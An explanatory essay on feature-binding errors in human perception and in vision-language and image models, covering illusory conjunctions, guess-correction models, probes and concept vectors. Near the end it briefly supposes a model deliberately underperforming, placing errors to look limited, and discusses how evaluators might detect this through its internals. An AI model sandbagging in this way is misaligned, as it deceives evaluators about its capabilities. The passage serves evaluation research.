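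These cases show a problem with the Codex paper's definition of misalignment. A person who reports a green rose after a brief flash could answer correctly with a longer look, and knows which answer the experimenter wants. Read literally, the definition would count that person as misaligned, which is absurd. Ability has to be tied to conditions, because being able to pair colours and shapes in 414 milliseconds is different from being able to do it in 117. If a system succeeds when given more time or steps, its earlier failure may still have been a capability limit under the earlier conditions. Evidence about whether it was trying would have to come from a change that adds no processing. If people stopped making illusory conjunctions at the same exposure once they were paid for correct answers, we would have reason to doubt that they had been trying before.

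### Subtracting the guesses

Measuring how often binding fails requires removing the guesses from the count. Suppose a person reports the colour of one item on each of 100 trials, choosing from seven colours. One is the item's own colour, two belong to other items on the card, and four are not on the card. The person gives the right colour 62 times, another item's colour 30 times and an absent colour 8 times.

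The absent colours show how often the person guesses. There are four of them and they received 8 reports, or 2 each. If guesses fall equally on every colour, the two colours from other items also received 2 guesses each:

30 − (2 × 8/4) = 30 − 4 = 26

So guessing explains 4 of the 30 reports and leaves 26 apparent binding errors. By the same reasoning, 2 of the 62 correct answers were lucky guesses. With 100 trials the estimate is rough, and the true number of binding errors could easily be ten higher or lower.

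The number of colours in each group matters as much as the number of reports. If only one colour had been absent and had still received 8 reports, guessing would explain 16 of the 30 and leave 14 unexplained. Treisman and Schmidt avoided this problem in their search experiment by using five colours, with three on each card. Apart from the target's own colour, two colours were present and two were absent, so they could compare the error rates directly.

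The subtraction is weak because it assumes that guesses fall equally on every colour, when they depend on what else the person saw. A person who missed the cube's colour but noticed some blue on the card may guess blue, and the subtraction then leaves too many apparent binding errors. But a person who clearly saw that the sphere was blue will avoid blue when guessing the cube's colour, and the subtraction then removes too many.

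### Modelling what happened before the answer

Ashby and colleagues (1996), in *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, call the traditional method of detecting illusory conjunctions "fundamentally flawed". According to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, many common measures don't separate registering a feature from binding it. Suppose a person pairs two colours correctly in 80% of the trials on which they register both. In good light they register both colours on 90 trials out of 100 and mispair them on 18. In dim light they register both on only 50 trials and mispair them on 10. The person makes fewer binding errors in dim light because they register both colours less often, not because they bind them better.

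Multinomial models deal with this by giving each hidden step its own probability. The model lists every route to each possible answer, multiplies the probabilities along a route and adds up the routes that end in the same answer. A stripped-down version for a cube, a sphere and three possible colours needs two probabilities. Let c be the chance that the person registers both colours and α the chance that they then pair them correctly. When they don't register both, they guess among the three colours:

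- Cube's own colour: cα + (1 − c)/3
- Sphere's colour: c(1 − α) + (1 − c)/3
- Absent colour: (1 − c)/3

If a person's answers fall into these groups 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the last line gives c = 0.7, and the second line then gives α of about 0.71. α would be 1 with perfect binding and 0.5 if the person paired the colours at random. Real models estimate the chance of registering each feature separately, so they can allow for a person who saw only one of the colours guessing differently from someone who saw neither.

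Ro and colleagues applied such a model to the answers of 18 people who saw a coloured triangle and a coloured diamond for 150 milliseconds. Participants first compared two letters at the ends of the display, then picked the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. They were right on 35.3% of trials, gave the right orientation with the diamond's colour on 23.2%, and made other errors on 41.5%. The model's estimate of α was 0.58, and Ro and colleagues conclude that many of the apparent illusory conjunctions were real rather than random guesses.

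An α so close to 0.5 could also mean that the person knew red and blue were both there, had no idea which was which, and picked one. The model can't distinguish this from a vivid impression of a triangle in the wrong colour. The difference matters little to the question of whether the pairing was available, because it was missing in both cases.

Ro and colleagues also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. An early signal linked to attention was weaker before ordinary errors than before correct answers, but it was not weaker before illusory conjunctions. A later signal linked to short-term memory was weaker for both kinds of error. The difference in the early signal supports the view that illusory conjunctions are more than ordinary errors in which people happen to pick the wrong colour, and this evidence doesn't depend on a method of counting guesses.

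Ashby and colleagues propose that binding fails because people are uncertain about where each feature is. If the red of the cube seems to come from near the sphere, people may attribute it to the sphere. This model fitted two new experiments better than a model derived from feature integration theory. *Independent Sampling of Features Enables Conscious Perception of Bound Objects* reaches a similar view by testing whether errors about an item's colour and errors about its identity occur together. The results suggest that attention samples each feature independently from a region of space or a stretch of time. These features belong together only if the region or stretch is narrow enough to contain a single object.

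On these accounts, items closer together should be easier to mix up, but the evidence is mixed. Treisman and Schmidt found no effect of distance, while Prinzmetal cites two other studies that found more errors between neighbours. In Prinzmetal's own results, false pluses were more common within a row than between rows at the same distance, which suggests that grouping matters too.

Binding errors also occur in hearing. In *Evidence for auditory feature integration with spatially distributed items*, Hall, Pastore and colleagues (2000) played ten trained musicians several notes at once, each seeming to come from a different place. The musicians had to say whether a particular instrument had played a particular pitch. On some trials, both the instrument and the pitch were present, but in different notes. Using probability models from research on vision, Hall and colleagues estimated that the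 musicians made illusory conjunctions at rates of 23% to 40%, and misheard the pitch or the instrument much less often.

### Donk's objection

Suppose a card shows a red T and a green O, and a person reports a green T. In Treisman's account, the person has wrongly combined the O's colour with the T's shape. Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, offers a simpler explanation that involves an error about shape but no binding error. The person mistook the O for a T and correctly reported its colour.

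Donk ran four experiments with a procedure designed to tell these two errors apart, and concluded that the conjunction errors between colour and identity did not come from faulty binding. Two more experiments used the standard procedure and produced apparent illusory conjunctions, which Donk attributes to confusion between the target and the other items.

This problem is harder to deal with than guessing, because subtracting guesses does not remove it. The mistaken answer always contains a colour from the card, so it is counted as a binding error. The experiment by Ro and colleagues may be open to the same objection. They chose a triangle and a diamond, which have parts in common, because pilot tests with more distinctive shapes produced far fewer illusory conjunctions. Those tests also produced fewer errors of other kinds, so the similar shapes may have made the whole task harder. But the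 model has no separate probability for mistaking the diamond for the triangle, so some of the errors attributed to bad binding could be that mistake.

Prinzmetal and colleagues (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, accept that people sometimes confuse the items, and that this can lead them to report illusory conjunctions. But they argue that many findings don't fit Donk's explanation, and that in many studies people really did fail to combine features correctly.

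Earlier experiments produced results of this kind. Treisman describes one in which people looked for a dollar sign in displays made of S's and diagonal lines, and often reported dollar signs that weren't there. If they were mistaking an S for a dollar sign, they should have reported about as many when the display contained only S's, but they reported far fewer. The illusory pluses are hard to explain on Donk's account for the same reason, since a lone line looks no more like a plus when the other line has a different orientation.

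The reply seems right that illusory conjunctions exist. But it doesn't show that every published error rate is accurate, because how often people mistake one item for another depends on the items. A researcher measuring how often people swap the colours of a cube and a sphere should also measure how often they mistake the sphere for a cube.

### Swaps and guesses in memory

Memory researchers face the same problem when people recall a scene after it has gone. In the usual task, a person sees several coloured items, waits, and then picks the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. Schneegans and Bays describe a standard model that treats each answer as one of three things: a memory of the right item, a memory of another item, or a random guess. In symbols, the probability of reporting colour r is:

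p(r) = T × f(r − t) + N × [f(r − n₁) + … + f(r − nₘ)]/m + G/2π

Colours are angles on the wheel. The right answer is t, the colours of the m other items are n₁ to nₘ, and f is a bell-shaped curve that allows for imprecise memory. T, N and G are the proportions of the three kinds of answer and add up to 1. We can estimate G from the answers that fall near none of the items' colours, much as we used the absent colours in the 100-trial example.

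But N may not measure what its users think it does. If someone is asked about the cube and answers "blue", they may remember a blue cube and a red sphere, or they may have forgotten the cube's colour and given the sphere's instead. A question about one item can't distinguish the two. Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026), in *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, therefore showed participants three coloured dots and, after four seconds, asked them to report the colour and location of all three, in any order. On some trials the experimenters supplied the colours or the locations as cues.

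The model classed 15.4% of responses as swaps with cues and about 3% without them. Tabi and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the cues inflate the first. Someone who remembers blue but has forgotten where it was may assign it to a location the experimenter has supplied, which looks like a swap.

Even among the uncued errors, many were not true exchanges. Two-way swaps, in which two dots traded colours, made up 63% of the errors when people reported location first and 43% when they reported colour first. The rest were one-way errors, in which one dot took on another's feature while the person forgot and guessed something about the other dot. Both kinds also occurred in a second experiment, which showed the dots one after another. Across the two experiments, nearly half of the errors that researchers would ordinarily call misbinding were one-way.

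When someone reports the same colour twice, the model counts one report as a memory and the other as a guess, which may be wrong. For example, if a person correctly remembers that the sphere was blue and then calls the cube blue as well, the model counts the second answer as a guess, even if it also came from the sphere.

Tabi and colleagues say they have not fully separated genuine errors from strategic guesses, in which an unsure person deliberately picks a colour they remember from somewhere in the scene. They recommend asking people how confident they are. In earlier work they cite, when people gave another item's colour with low confidence, it was about equally likely to come from any of the other items, as a guess would be. When people were confident, the colour tended to come from the other item that best matched the cue, such as the one nearest a cued location.

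## Binding errors in vision-language and image models

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues gave AI models versions of the tasks that psychologists use to study binding. They measured accuracy instead of response time, as psychologists sometimes do when they make people answer quickly. They tested four models that take in pictures and answer in text (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Google Parti and Google Muse). All eight are now old, so their scores are out of date, but the experiments are still a good guide to what a binding failure looks like.

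### Searching, counting and describing

The search experiment used pictures with 4 to 50 distractors (items other than the target). In the feature search, the models had to say whether there was a green shape among red circles. In the conjunction search, they looked for a green L among red L's and green T's. Campbell and colleagues also made three-dimensional versions with spheres and cubes. Each of the four sets had 1,000 pictures, half of them with a target.

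All four models answered every feature search correctly, however many distractors there were. In the conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of objects grew.

The pictures in the counting experiment held 1 to 20 objects. In some pictures the objects were identical, in others they differed only in colour or only in shape, and in the rest every object had its own colour and shape. The models counted best when objects differed in both colour and shape, and worst when they were identical. Their accuracy was very high up to about five objects and fell sharply from six. The image generators had a similar limit when asked to draw one to ten of a given food or animal.

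Campbell and colleagues attribute the effect of variety to interference, since identical objects use the same codes. The counting result is weaker evidence for this than the search result, because the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving a total. A model that has to write "red circle" a dozen times may repeat it too many or too few times, which is less likely when every entry is different.

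In the third experiment, the models listed the colour and shape of every object in a scene of 10 to 15 flat objects or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. The score was the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. The image generators instead drew scenes of real-world objects from a written list, and people matched the objects in the pictures to the list.

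Campbell and colleagues varied how many "feature triplets" each scene contained. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Both kinds of model made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets. Errors also rose with the number of objects.

### One triplet by hand

A red cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere form a triplet, because the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. If we ignore which colour goes with which shape, the scene has two reds, one blue, one cube and two spheres. The only other scene with those counts is a blue cube and two red spheres, so the binding error to look for is a blue cube.

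A model that loses track of which colour goes with which shape should do better on scenes whose objects share colours or shapes, because more of the possible pairings are correct. For a red cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere, there are three ways to assign the colours, and two of them give the right scene. A model that paired colours and shapes at random would therefore be right two times in three. For a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cone, which share no colours or shapes, there are six ways and only one is right.

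A model that kept no pairings of features would tend to do better on scenes with many triplets, but Campbell and colleagues found that models did worse on them. This suggests that the models kept some pairings and lost more of them when objects shared features. A plausible reason is that a shared feature is an ambiguous cue. In a scene with a blue sphere, a red sphere and a red cube, "blue" matches one object, but "sphere" and "red" each match two.

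### How newer models do

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, ran a conjunction search for a red T among red L's and black T's. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right on half the trials, which is chance, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini was right on 54%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each right on 49 of 50 trials. When asked to count up to four T's hidden among L's, they gave the exact number on 97% and 99% of trials, respectively. The collapse that Campbell and colleagues reported is no longer typical of leading models on displays of this size.

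GPT-5.5 seems to avoid these errors by reasoning longer. Wick counted the reasoning tokens it produced before answering. When the target was present, each extra letter added about five tokens to the conjunction search and almost none to the feature search, much as extra letters add time to a person's search. When all the letters were black and there was no T to find, its reasoning grew from about 80 tokens with four letters to 422 with 32. Opus 4.8, which adjusts its own amount of reasoning, used only about five tokens on a typical conjunction trial and was just as accurate, so long written reasoning is not the only way to avoid the errors.

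Smaller models that answer immediately still have trouble with binding. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three light Google models that did not reason before answering. The target was a solid yellow square or cube among up to 256 items. The models made errors on fewer than 5% of trials when the target had a unique colour, but on 40% to 50% of trials in the harder conjunction searches with many items. Tasks that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.82 between their error rates.

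There is less evidence about the cause of errors in newer image generators, because the GenEval 2 and SANEval scores don't show whether shared features cause them.

### Which other explanations survive

The feature search did not get harder as distractors were added, so crowding alone does not explain the errors. Inattention to the prompt does not explain them either, because a model that ignored the question could not have answered every feature search correctly. In the scene descriptions, all the flat pictures came with the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain why some produced more errors than others.

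Image resolution is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because telling an L from a T takes finer detail than telling green from red. A model that could not make out fine detail would therefore also do worse on the conjunction search. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked GPT-4o to locate one circle that was larger than the rest, a task that requires no binding of colour to shape. When the difference in size was large, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time regardless of the number of circles. When the difference was small, it was right 43% of the time, and its accuracy fell as circles were added. A drop in accuracy as items are added is therefore not enough to show that a model has a binding problem.

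Wick tested resolution directly by blurring the letters without changing their colours or positions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target when the letters were smears a few pixels wide. This shows that those two models did not need fine detail, but they were not the ones that had failed. Campbell and colleagues' experiment with three-dimensional pictures provides better evidence about the older models. Their accuracy fell in the same way, although spheres and cubes are easier to tell apart than L's and T's.

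A model that defaults to "yes" or "no" when unsure can also appear to have a binding problem. Nearly all the errors in Wick's conjunction search were misses. Since GPT-4o was at chance with 32 letters, it must have answered "no" almost every time. An illusory conjunction would be the opposite error, a report of a red T that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues found strong biases in both directions. With 256 items, their models reported absent targets more than half the time in the simplest conjunction search. In a three-dimensional search that combined colour, shape and texture, they almost never reported an absent target but missed as many as 79% of the targets that were present. Scene descriptions are better evidence than searches because they don't allow a default "yes" or "no".

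Campbell and colleagues' experiments also leave open the possibility that models fail on combinations that are rare in their training data. A model may have seen few purple umbrellas, which would explain why it has trouble with them in general, but not why it has more trouble describing the same umbrella next to a purple star and a green umbrella. The two explanations are harder to separate for image generators, because the prompts used real objects. A request for a red apple, a red banana and a yellow apple contains both a triplet and a banana of an unusual colour. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to keep the target the same and change only its neighbours.

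### Codes that share parts and codes that don't

In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue that a model can't generalise without representing objects in a way that lets them interfere. The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people run into similar limits in tasks as different as remembering digits and judging the number of dots at a glance, and concluded that this was probably a coincidence.

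A scene can be represented with a compositional code or a conjunctive code. A compositional code has one element for each feature and reuses it for every object that has the feature. A conjunctive code has a separate element for each combination of features. Campbell and colleagues' flat scenes used 15 colours and 15 shapes, which take 30 elements in a compositional code and 225 in a conjunctive code. Adding ten sizes would raise these numbers to 40 and 2,250.

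The compositional code also lets a system represent a teal umbrella even if it has never encountered one, and immediately apply what it has learned about teal things. A purely conjunctive code needs a new element for a teal umbrella, and nothing learned about other teal objects or other umbrellas carries over to it.

A compositional code can become ambiguous when a scene contains two objects. A red cube and a blue sphere activate "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", and so do a blue cube and a red sphere, so something else has to record which feature goes with which. In a conjunctive code, the two scenes activate different elements and don't interfere with each other, but the code doesn't generalise.

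Sharing parts also makes codes more alike, and so easier to confuse. In a later draft of the paper, Frankland, Webb and colleagues give the example of a system that has 1,000 bits for each object and divides them evenly among four properties. Two objects that share three of the four properties can differ in at most 250 bits, so less noise is needed to turn one into the other than if their codes could differ in any of the 1,000 bits. The risk of confusion grows with every object the system has to keep apart at the same time.

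Frankland, Webb and Cohen built a small neural network to show that this could explain human limits. It stores the pairings in a scene as temporary connections between codes for colours and codes for locations. Given a location, the network settles on a colour. It was nearly always right with a few items but got abruptly worse between three and four, as people do.

The first version of the paper calls this trade-off the "curse of compositionality", and later versions call it the "curse of generalization". The new name also covers similarity between values of the same property. If a system has learned to avoid red berries, coding red and orange alike helps it to be wary of orange ones too, but also makes the two colours easier to confuse. *Bound by semanticity* derives a related trade-off mathematically and predicts that a system's capacity to process n inputs at once falls in proportion to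 1/n.

A system can avoid the trade-off either by processing objects one at a time, which is slow, or by building conjunctive codes for the combinations it meets often, which takes a lot of practice. If common combinations get their own codes, interference should be worst for rare ones. Finding that a model fails mainly on rare combinations therefore doesn't refute the interference account.

### Are binding errors evidence of a compositional code?

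Campbell and colleagues conclude from this theory that a model that makes binding errors must have learned compositional codes, because its representations of different objects would not interfere if it used only conjunctive ones. They see the errors as a side effect of these useful compositional codes, so they doubt that fine-tuning could remove the errors without harming generalisation.

Wrong answers alone aren't enough to infer that a model uses compositional representations, because noise can also corrupt a conjunctive code, which represents each combination of features as a unit. But if all the codes were equally far apart, noise would turn a red cube into a green cone as readily as into a blue cube, regardless of what else was in the scene. The inference therefore requires errors that recombine features from the scene and become more frequent as objects share more features. *Levels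 of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a second condition explicit: such errors suggest that the system both uses compositional representations and processes several of them in parallel.

GPT-5.5 rarely fails at conjunction search, but this also doesn't show that it has switched to conjunctive codes, since it may just be better at keeping track of pairings. The older models can't have been purely compositional, because with no record of the pairings they would have done better on scenes with more overlap, and they did worse. They probably had compositional codes along with some imperfect way of binding them. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes one candidate, a set of internal markers for objects' positions.

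### Looking at the codes themselves

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for "concept vectors" in three open models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3). These vectors are directions in a model's internal representations that stand for concepts such as "red" or "red square".

Their most successful method was simple. They showed a model pictures of a single red square in 81 positions and averaged its representations of the square. They then subtracted the average representation across all concepts, which removed whatever any object on a plain background would produce, and scaled the result to a length of one:

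v = (μ − μ₀) / |μ − μ₀|

Here μ is the average for red squares and μ₀ is the overall average. They did this for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, then compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither, and it hardly mattered which colour or shape they shared. A compositional code should produce this pattern, whereas a purely conjunctive code should make all the pairs about equally dissimilar. So for these three models, inferring compositional codes from binding errors gives the right answer.

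Savietto and colleagues also tested whether the models use these vectors. To turn red into blue, they measured how far each internal representation h pointed in the red direction, removed that amount and added the same amount of blue:

h′ = h − (h · v_red) v_red + (h · v_red) v_blue

After this change, Qwen described a photograph of a red rose as showing a blue one. Across 60 photographs, the models reported the substituted colour 85% to 96% of the time. Replacing a whole combination, such as a red square with a blue triangle, was harder. The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still describe a third object correctly. Qwen did this 78% of the time, Gemma 75% and InternVL 36%.

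Savietto and colleagues also tried vectors taken from probes. The probes detected colours with at least 99% accuracy, but their vectors changed the reported colour only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma. The vectors were therefore mostly not the directions those two models use.

Finally, Savietto and colleagues tested whether the vectors predicted errors. The models looked for one of the 36 combinations among 2 to 40 distractors. For each picture, the researchers calculated how similar the target's vector was to that of the most similar distractor. They then grouped the trials by this similarity and correlated it with accuracy. The correlations were between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

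These results count against two of the remaining explanations. A fixed habit of saying "yes" would produce more false reports but fewer misses, and both became more common as similarity rose. Rare combinations are also a poor explanation, because the same 36 targets appeared with varying proportions of distractors that shared a feature with them.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, however, because they come from averages over groups of trials, which smooth out most of the variation between individual pictures. Similarity also depends mainly on whether two objects share a feature, so the vectors may predict little that an evaluator couldn't predict by looking at the picture. Savietto and colleagues didn't test whether moving two vectors further apart would make the errors go away, so they haven't shown that similarity causes the errors.

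A second task suggests that the vectors do help predict the models' behaviour. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and chose the one closest to a given colour. Their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity of the colours' vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with the distance between the hues (0.60 to 0.66). *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports a comparable result for language models. When a question requires two facts in succession, the angle between the model's representations of the two steps predicts whether the model will combine them successfully.

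### The signature, and what else could produce it

The sign of interference is that errors increase with shared features while the number of objects stays the same. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) built a test of this kind for models that describe pictures, using scenes of exactly 10 objects that contain 5, 10, 15 or 20 triplets. An evaluator could test an image generator with requests like these:

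| Request | Triplets | Chance that random pairing is right |
|---|---|---|
| A red cube, a blue sphere, a green cone and a yellow cylinder | 0 | 1 in 24 |
| A red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere | 4 | 2 in 3 |
| A red cube, a red sphere, a red cone and a red cylinder | 0 | Certain |

A generator that suffers from interference should do worse on the second request than on the first, even though random guessing is more likely to be right on the second. It should combine the requested features wrongly, for example by drawing two red cubes and two blue spheres. The evaluator should count missing objects separately, since a model that leaves out near-duplicates would also score badly on the second request. The third request has a repeated colour but no colours to swap, so failure there suggests trouble with repetition or with drawing four objects.

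The request for a red cube and a blue sphere contains no triplets. If a generator often swaps those two colours but does no worse when objects share features, this kind of interference is unlikely to be its main problem.

A model that can draw the right scene might still show part of the same signature. If training had rewarded colourful pictures, the generator might recolour objects whenever a request repeated a colour, and so do worse on the second request than on the first. But it should also get the third request wrong, and the reward would not limit it to the colours that the user named, so the controls would probably reveal the difference.

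Saving effort is a more realistic cause. In Wick's conjunction search with 32 letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 90% of the time when it answered directly and 98% when it could reason first. If a model decides how much to reason, and its training favoured short answers, it will make most of its errors on the scenes with the most overlap, because those need the most reasoning. Opus 4.8 shows how this might happen, though in a task with a single feature. In 100 trials where every bar was vertical, it was asked whether any bar was tilted. It barely reasoned and was right 51 times. GPT-5.5 reasoned at length and made no mistakes.

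Wick recommends giving models the same fixed amount of reasoning. If that removes the errors, the evaluator would still have to show that the model could tell the user wanted the extra care before calling the errors a failure to follow intent.

A model could also fail on purpose, making more mistakes in scenes where objects share more features so as to look limited. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no pattern of outputs can rule this out. But to place its errors so precisely, the model would have to work out which features the objects share, and an evaluator who could examine its internals might find the correct pairing of features and objects there.

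## When the model holds the pairing but does not use it

Finding the correct pairing inside a model would not prove that the model failed on purpose, because the model may not use the pairing when it produces its output. Such a readout failure fits neither "cannot" nor "will not", because the model has the information but nothing suggests that it is pursuing a different goal.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could count the blocks of each colour in an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, given two views of it. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, the best of 16 models 7.2%, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B 3.0%. The researchers then trained a probe on the numbers that Qwen's vision component passes to its language component. The probe got every count right for 65.0% of the objects, which shows that the language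 component received much of the information it needed but did not use it.

### One pairing, one bit

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* defines a measure of how much binding information a representation holds. It describes each scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F records which features are present anywhere in the scene. The object code O records which objects (combinations of features) are present.

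| Scene | F (red, blue, cube, sphere) | O (red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere) |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The two scenes have the same F, so only O tells them apart. If Z is the model's internal representation of the scene, its binding information is the mutual information between O and Z:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

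H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after. If the two scenes are equally likely, H(O) is one bit. A representation that records only the features removes none of that uncertainty, so it holds zero bits of information about the objects. One that keeps the pairing holds the full bit, and one that always leaves us 90% sure of the right scene holds about 0.53 bits.

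This measure can also count information that has nothing to do with pairing. Suppose we add two more scenes, a green cube with a yellow sphere and a yellow cube with a green sphere, and make all four equally likely. H(O) is now two bits. A representation that records only the features can tell the red-and-blue scenes from the green-and-yellow ones, so it scores one bit without having paired anything. The paper therefore also defines a conditional form, which removes what the features explain:

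I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The subtraction works because anyone who knows which objects are present also knows which features are present. The representation that records only features now scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and a perfect one scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

### Estimating the bits with a probe

The researchers can't calculate H(O | Z) directly for a large model, so they train a probe to read Z and give a probability for each possible object. On average, the probe's loss in bits can't be lower than H(O | Z). Subtracting the loss from H(O) therefore gives a cautious estimate of the binding information, which is too low if the probe is poor. The conditional form can give an estimate that is too high, because it also subtracts an estimate of the feature information, which may be too low.

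The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, which divides a picture into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a spatial token, for each patch. It also keeps a summary token for the whole picture. Each test picture showed 18 of the 64 possible combinations of eight colours and eight shapes, which gave 39.9 bits to recover.

| What the probe read | Type of probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share after removing features |
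|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Neural network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | Attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

If the neural network missed nothing, the summary token holds less than half of the binding information, while the spatial tokens hold nearly all of it. An evaluator who tested only the summary token would wrongly conclude that the model never computed most of the pairings.

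*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) shows that a summary of a whole picture can lose a pairing. The researchers put one small target among 10 to 50 other objects and trained several probes to name its colour and shape from the same frozen encoder. A probe scored only if it was right about both the original picture and a copy with a different target. Probes that read a summary of the whole picture got at most 3.5%, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A probe that learned which patches to attend to got 93.5%, and one that received the target's location got 99.3%.

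Averaging explains much of the loss. If the target covers 5 of 500 patches, changing it moves the average only 1% as far as it moves those five patches, and changes to the other objects also move the average. The gap was smaller in photographs. When two questions were about different objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal, the attention probe got both colours right 17% of the time and the summary probes about 4%. Even with the location supplied, both colours were right only 33% of the time, so readout was not the only problem in photographs.

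### CLIP's two halves

CLIP turns a picture and a caption each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption over one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time on simple rendered shapes and 50% on coloured animals; guessing would give 50% on either. From this test alone, CLIP seems to encode the features but not how they go together.

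But both the picture's embedding and the caption's contained the pairing. Linear probes trained to identify the colour of a particular shape were right 96% of the time from the picture's embedding and 100% from the caption's, even for pairings that were not in the probes' training data. The information was lost only when CLIP compared the two embeddings.

Koishigarina and colleagues then left CLIP unchanged and put a single matrix A between its halves:

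score = (picture embedding) · A (caption embedding)

They trained the matrix to score correct captions higher than ones with shuffled pairings. On the rendered shapes, accuracy rose from 58% to 95%, compared with 100% when they retrained all of CLIP. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with CLIP's 428 million. Because it takes only the caption's embedding as input, it cannot restore a pairing that the embedding has lost. The gains were smaller on photographs, where accuracy on a test of attributes rose from 63% to 69%.

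In some systems the scoring rule is at fault. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, prove that a score that treats a caption as an unordered bag of words must give "a cube left of a sphere" and "a sphere left of a cube" the same value, however good the encoder is. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's own score, which gives the two captions different values but still picks the right one only about half the time. Li and colleagues recovered the direction from the same frozen features by finding where each noun best matched the picture and comparing the two positions. Their method has no trained parts, so it can't have learned the answer from examples.

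### Why the halves disagree

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation for CLIP's failure by studying its binding function, the rule that turns a scene's features into an embedding. Probes can find the pairing because the embedding of a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one embedding for each object. Subtracting the embedding for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives a result that behaves like the embedding of the scene with the cube changed to blue.

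The problem is how CLIP builds each object's embedding. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of the scene's features, then tested them on combinations left out of training. With enough training data, the predicted embeddings showed the right features more than 80% of the time, but for CLIP's image embeddings, they showed the right objects at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned many combinations one by one, somewhat like a conjunctive code, so its image and text encoders have no shared rule that would make their embeddings of a new combination match.

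A simpler rule is to multiply each object's colour by its shape, then add the results. Suppose red is 1, blue is 2, a cube is 3 and a sphere is 4. In the running example, the red cube and blue sphere give 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, while the swapped scene gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Simply adding all four numbers would give 10 for both scenes. Uselis and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and those that learned to bind new combinations had embeddings that fitted a rule with products of this general kind. The models needed to see about half of the possible objects in training when there were 400, but only about 30% when there were 2,500 or more.

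This shows that models of CLIP's general design can bind, but the explanation of CLIP's own behavior is less certain. A rule that is hard for these small networks to predict might be simple in some other form, and nobody has yet given CLIP a simpler rule to see whether its image and text encoders then agree.

If the account is right, a matrix that aligns the halves on familiar combinations may fail on new ones. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can fully align existing vision and language representations, and that larger models won't solve this because the mismatch comes from the data. A matrix could still carry colour pairings across in simple scenes while much else stays unaligned.

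### What image generators read

Many image generators get their prompts through a text encoder, but looking for the pairing there can mislead, as Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. They replaced each word's embedding in a prompt with an average of that word's embeddings from unrelated sentences where it had the same position. The average for "red" keeps the word's meaning and its position in the prompt, but contains nothing about the cube beside it.

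Three generators (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein) drew pictures from these stripped embeddings. An AI judge rated the pictures about as highly as those drawn from the normal embeddings, including for prompts that required binding. The part that draws must therefore have worked out the pairings from the words and their order. If such a generator swaps the colours of the cube and the sphere, a probe that finds the right pairing in the text embeddings may have found something the generator doesn't normally use. The fault could be a capability limit in the part that draws.

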